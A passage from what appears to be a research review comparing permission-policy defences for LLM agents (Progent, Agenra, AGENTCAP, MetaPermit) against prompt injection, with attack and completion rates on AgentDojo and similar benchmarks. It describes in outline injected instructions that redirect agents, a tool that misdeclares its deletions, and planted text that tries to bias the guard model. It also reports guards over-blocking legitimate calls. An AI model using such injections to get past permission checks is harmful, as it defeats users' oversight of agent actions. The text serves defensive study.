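If the agent tries to send the report to a stranger, the model should flag the arguments as not fitting, and rule 4 blocks the call. The same model could detect that the file holds the whole report or that the message has already gone out, because its input includes earlier results. But none of the five questions covers either case, so the outcome depends on how the model applies "fit".

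### Attack and completion rates

The tests of these systems plant instructions in content the agent reads while working on an ordinary task. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the planted goal. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and AgentDyn adds more open-ended tasks. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) cover other tools and attacks. Shivakumar and colleagues used their own report-delivery application.

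| System and test | Model | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | about the same |
| Agenra, report delivery | Qwen | 15 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 → 5 of 20 |
| Agenra, report delivery | Hermes | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 → 10 of 20 |
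| AGENTCAP, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AGENTCAP, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| AGENTCAP, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| AGENTCAP, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |
| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Qwen3-235B | 26.49% → 0% | 62.37% → 50.13% |
| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% → 0.08% | 62.77% → 53.92% |
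| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Qwen3-8B | 9.01% → 1.50% | 45.63% → 31.94% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the attacks and models differ. However, Suresh and Gao ran Progent and AGENTCAP on the same AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o. Attack success was about equal, but Progent completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AGENTCAP. Without attacks, Progent completed 68.04%, AGENTCAP 78.35%, and an unprotected agent about 81%. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's generated rules often restrict arguments to values the model expected, which blocks legitimate calls.

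This contradicts Shi and colleagues' finding that Progent preserves task completion. The attack rates are harder to compare because Suresh and Gao restored two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues had excluded. Those attacks steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, which Progent doesn't try to prevent. AGENTCAP also lowered task completion when there was no attack, by between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points across the four settings. Suresh and Gao ran each setting only once.

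MetaPermit's losses are mostly in the open-ended tasks. With Qwen3-235B, completion fell from 45% to 9% in shopping, from 61% to 15% in daily-life tasks and from 69% to 19% in GitHub tasks. AgentDyn includes third-party instructions that the agent may need to follow, and a strict test of whether arguments fit the user's request tends to block them. NOMOS had the same problem in Slack, where the agent had to contact people whose names it found in messages.

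Agenra's trials provide little evidence about the value of its extra records. The trials used an earlier policy that lacked exact-call approval and the rule on where a message's body came from. A guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand for this task did as well as Agenra. They also ran three configurations of Claude models on banking and GitHub tasks. None of the GitHub attacks succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show a security benefit.

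An attack rate can also hide permissions that a system leaves open, because it counts only calls that the agent actually makes. Sharma and colleagues offered each system calls that a task didn't need, whether or not an agent would have requested them. Their score is the weighted share that the system allows:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered).

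A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. Five systems were tested on AgentDojo, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode. Two of the five had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other but differed by 37 percentage points in tasks completed, and the one that leaked less completed more. Good security results therefore don't always come from refusing useful work, but neither the attack rate nor the completion rate measures how much permission a system leaves open.

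### The contribution of default-deny

None of the four papers compares the same policy under default-deny and default-allow. The comparison would make little sense for Progent, which relied mainly on allow rules in the AgentDojo test because Shi and colleagues did not manually forbid any tools. Progent blocked any call those rules didn't match. Under default-allow, those calls would run, so the allow rules would restrict nothing.

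Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with the initial policy fixed for the whole task, and attack success fell from 39.9% to 2.5%. Allowing policy updates lowered it to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically. A task-specific allow list with default-deny therefore accounts for about 37 points of the 39-point drop. They also compared Progent with a filter that removes tools the task doesn't need but ignores arguments. With the filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks, which suggests that denying unlisted tools is less effective than also checking arguments. However, the two methods use different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of argument rules.

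MetaPermit never reaches its fallback, rule 9. The model's five answers can form 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations. Rules 7 and 8 allow eight of them, and rules 1 to 6 deny the other 88. If the model's output is unreadable, the software substitutes answers that rule 2 denies. MetaPermit would make the same decisions if rule 9 allowed everything, so its protection comes from the model's answers and the six rules that deny calls.

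Suresh and Gao didn't switch off individual checks in the benchmarks, but in a smaller scripted scenario they compared AGENTCAP with a version that had only expiry times and call budgets. The reduced version let eight calls through before its budget ran out, while AGENTCAP completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. Expiry and budgets limit how long and how often an agent can misuse a permission, but they don't distinguish a bad call from a good one. In Agenra's agent trials, the effect of its fallback can't be separated from the effects of its other checks.

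### Mistakes in the policy

All four systems depend on someone describing what the agent should be able to do. Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's benchmark policies from the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. They froze the policies before testing and included no rules that recognise particular attacks. But they knew which tasks the agent would have to complete, so completion rates may be lower for tasks a policy's author hasn't seen. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't protect an argument or hadn't marked a source as untrusted.

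Suresh and Gao's partial solution is a program that checks the whole policy before it is used. In a customer-service policy, the program found that the agent could never delete a customer record, because deletion first required permissions that conflicted with a forbidden combination. They acknowledge that the program can't correct a policy that trusts the wrong source.

Progent removes most of the work of writing policies, but it still needs someone to judge expansions of the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates in AgentDojo were expansions, and that their main results assume a user who approves all of them. That assumption is realistic because people readily approve prompts. No attack succeeded when a careful reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous request or a mistaken approval can still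 give the agent too much permission.

MetaPermit needs no new rules for each task, but the model's answers can be wrong. Ma and colleagues call their guarantee "architectural rather than semantic", meaning that the same answers always produce the same decision, whether or not the answers are true. They ran each of 50 decisions 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the decisions, while the final result stayed the same for 42%. When a model gave the verdict directly, the verdict stayed the same for 32%.

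Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker has to corrupt several answers at once. They tested this with 95 malicious calls, accompanied by planted text that revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. MetaPermit blocked all 95, although the text lowered the model's estimate of risk in 16.8% of cases. The judgment of whether the arguments fit the request was enough on its own to block every call.

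They also say that retrieved text can't affect the answers about whether the user wants an action and how clear the request is. But one model produces all five answers from a prompt that includes earlier tool results, and in the same test those two answers changed in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Random variation could explain such small changes, but the design doesn't rule out interference. Using separate models that see only the user's request would rule it out.

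MetaPermit also did better than asking the same model for a direct verdict. In a sample with Qwen3-235B, it completed 29.25% of tasks, compared with 12.75% for the direct verdict, and attack success was at or near zero for both. Ma and colleagues describe the output format as the only difference between the two. However, only MetaPermit's printed prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain planted instructions, so some of the improvement may come from that warning.

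### What the proofs leave out

Shivakumar and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of the code that makes Agenra's decisions. For example, if a rule says that a message's body must come from a particular tool, Agenra never approves a body from anywhere else. These proofs cover the deployed decision code, whereas Cedar's cover a model of its decision program. Agenra's proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs tools, and they assume that the software handles one call at a time.

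The proofs also do not cover the tools' descriptions. In one test, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that deleted more files than its description declared. Agenra approved the call based on the description, and the tool deleted a file that no permission covered. Similarly, a tool meant to select a report's public fields could include a private one, and Agenra would still label the result "Public".

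The policy can also omit a requirement. Agenra's original rules didn't restrict where a message's body came from, so they would have allowed five calls with the wrong body that were captured during the agent trials. A new rule required the body to come from the public-fields tool, which blocked all five calls and still allowed all six legitimate ways of completing the task. But an agent could still run that tool on an attacker's text instead of the report, and blocking this required another rule on the tool's input.

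Shivakumar and colleagues reply that they state these assumptions, and that enforcement can't infer a requirement nobody has written down. They also provide a search that looks for forbidden sequences of calls before the agent runs, using a supplied list of possible tool results. When the limit on sends was raised to two, the search found the second message that this allowed. It took under a second for sequences of up to six events and about 154 seconds for eight, so it is practical only for short tasks. They haven't yet studied how easily developers can write these policies.
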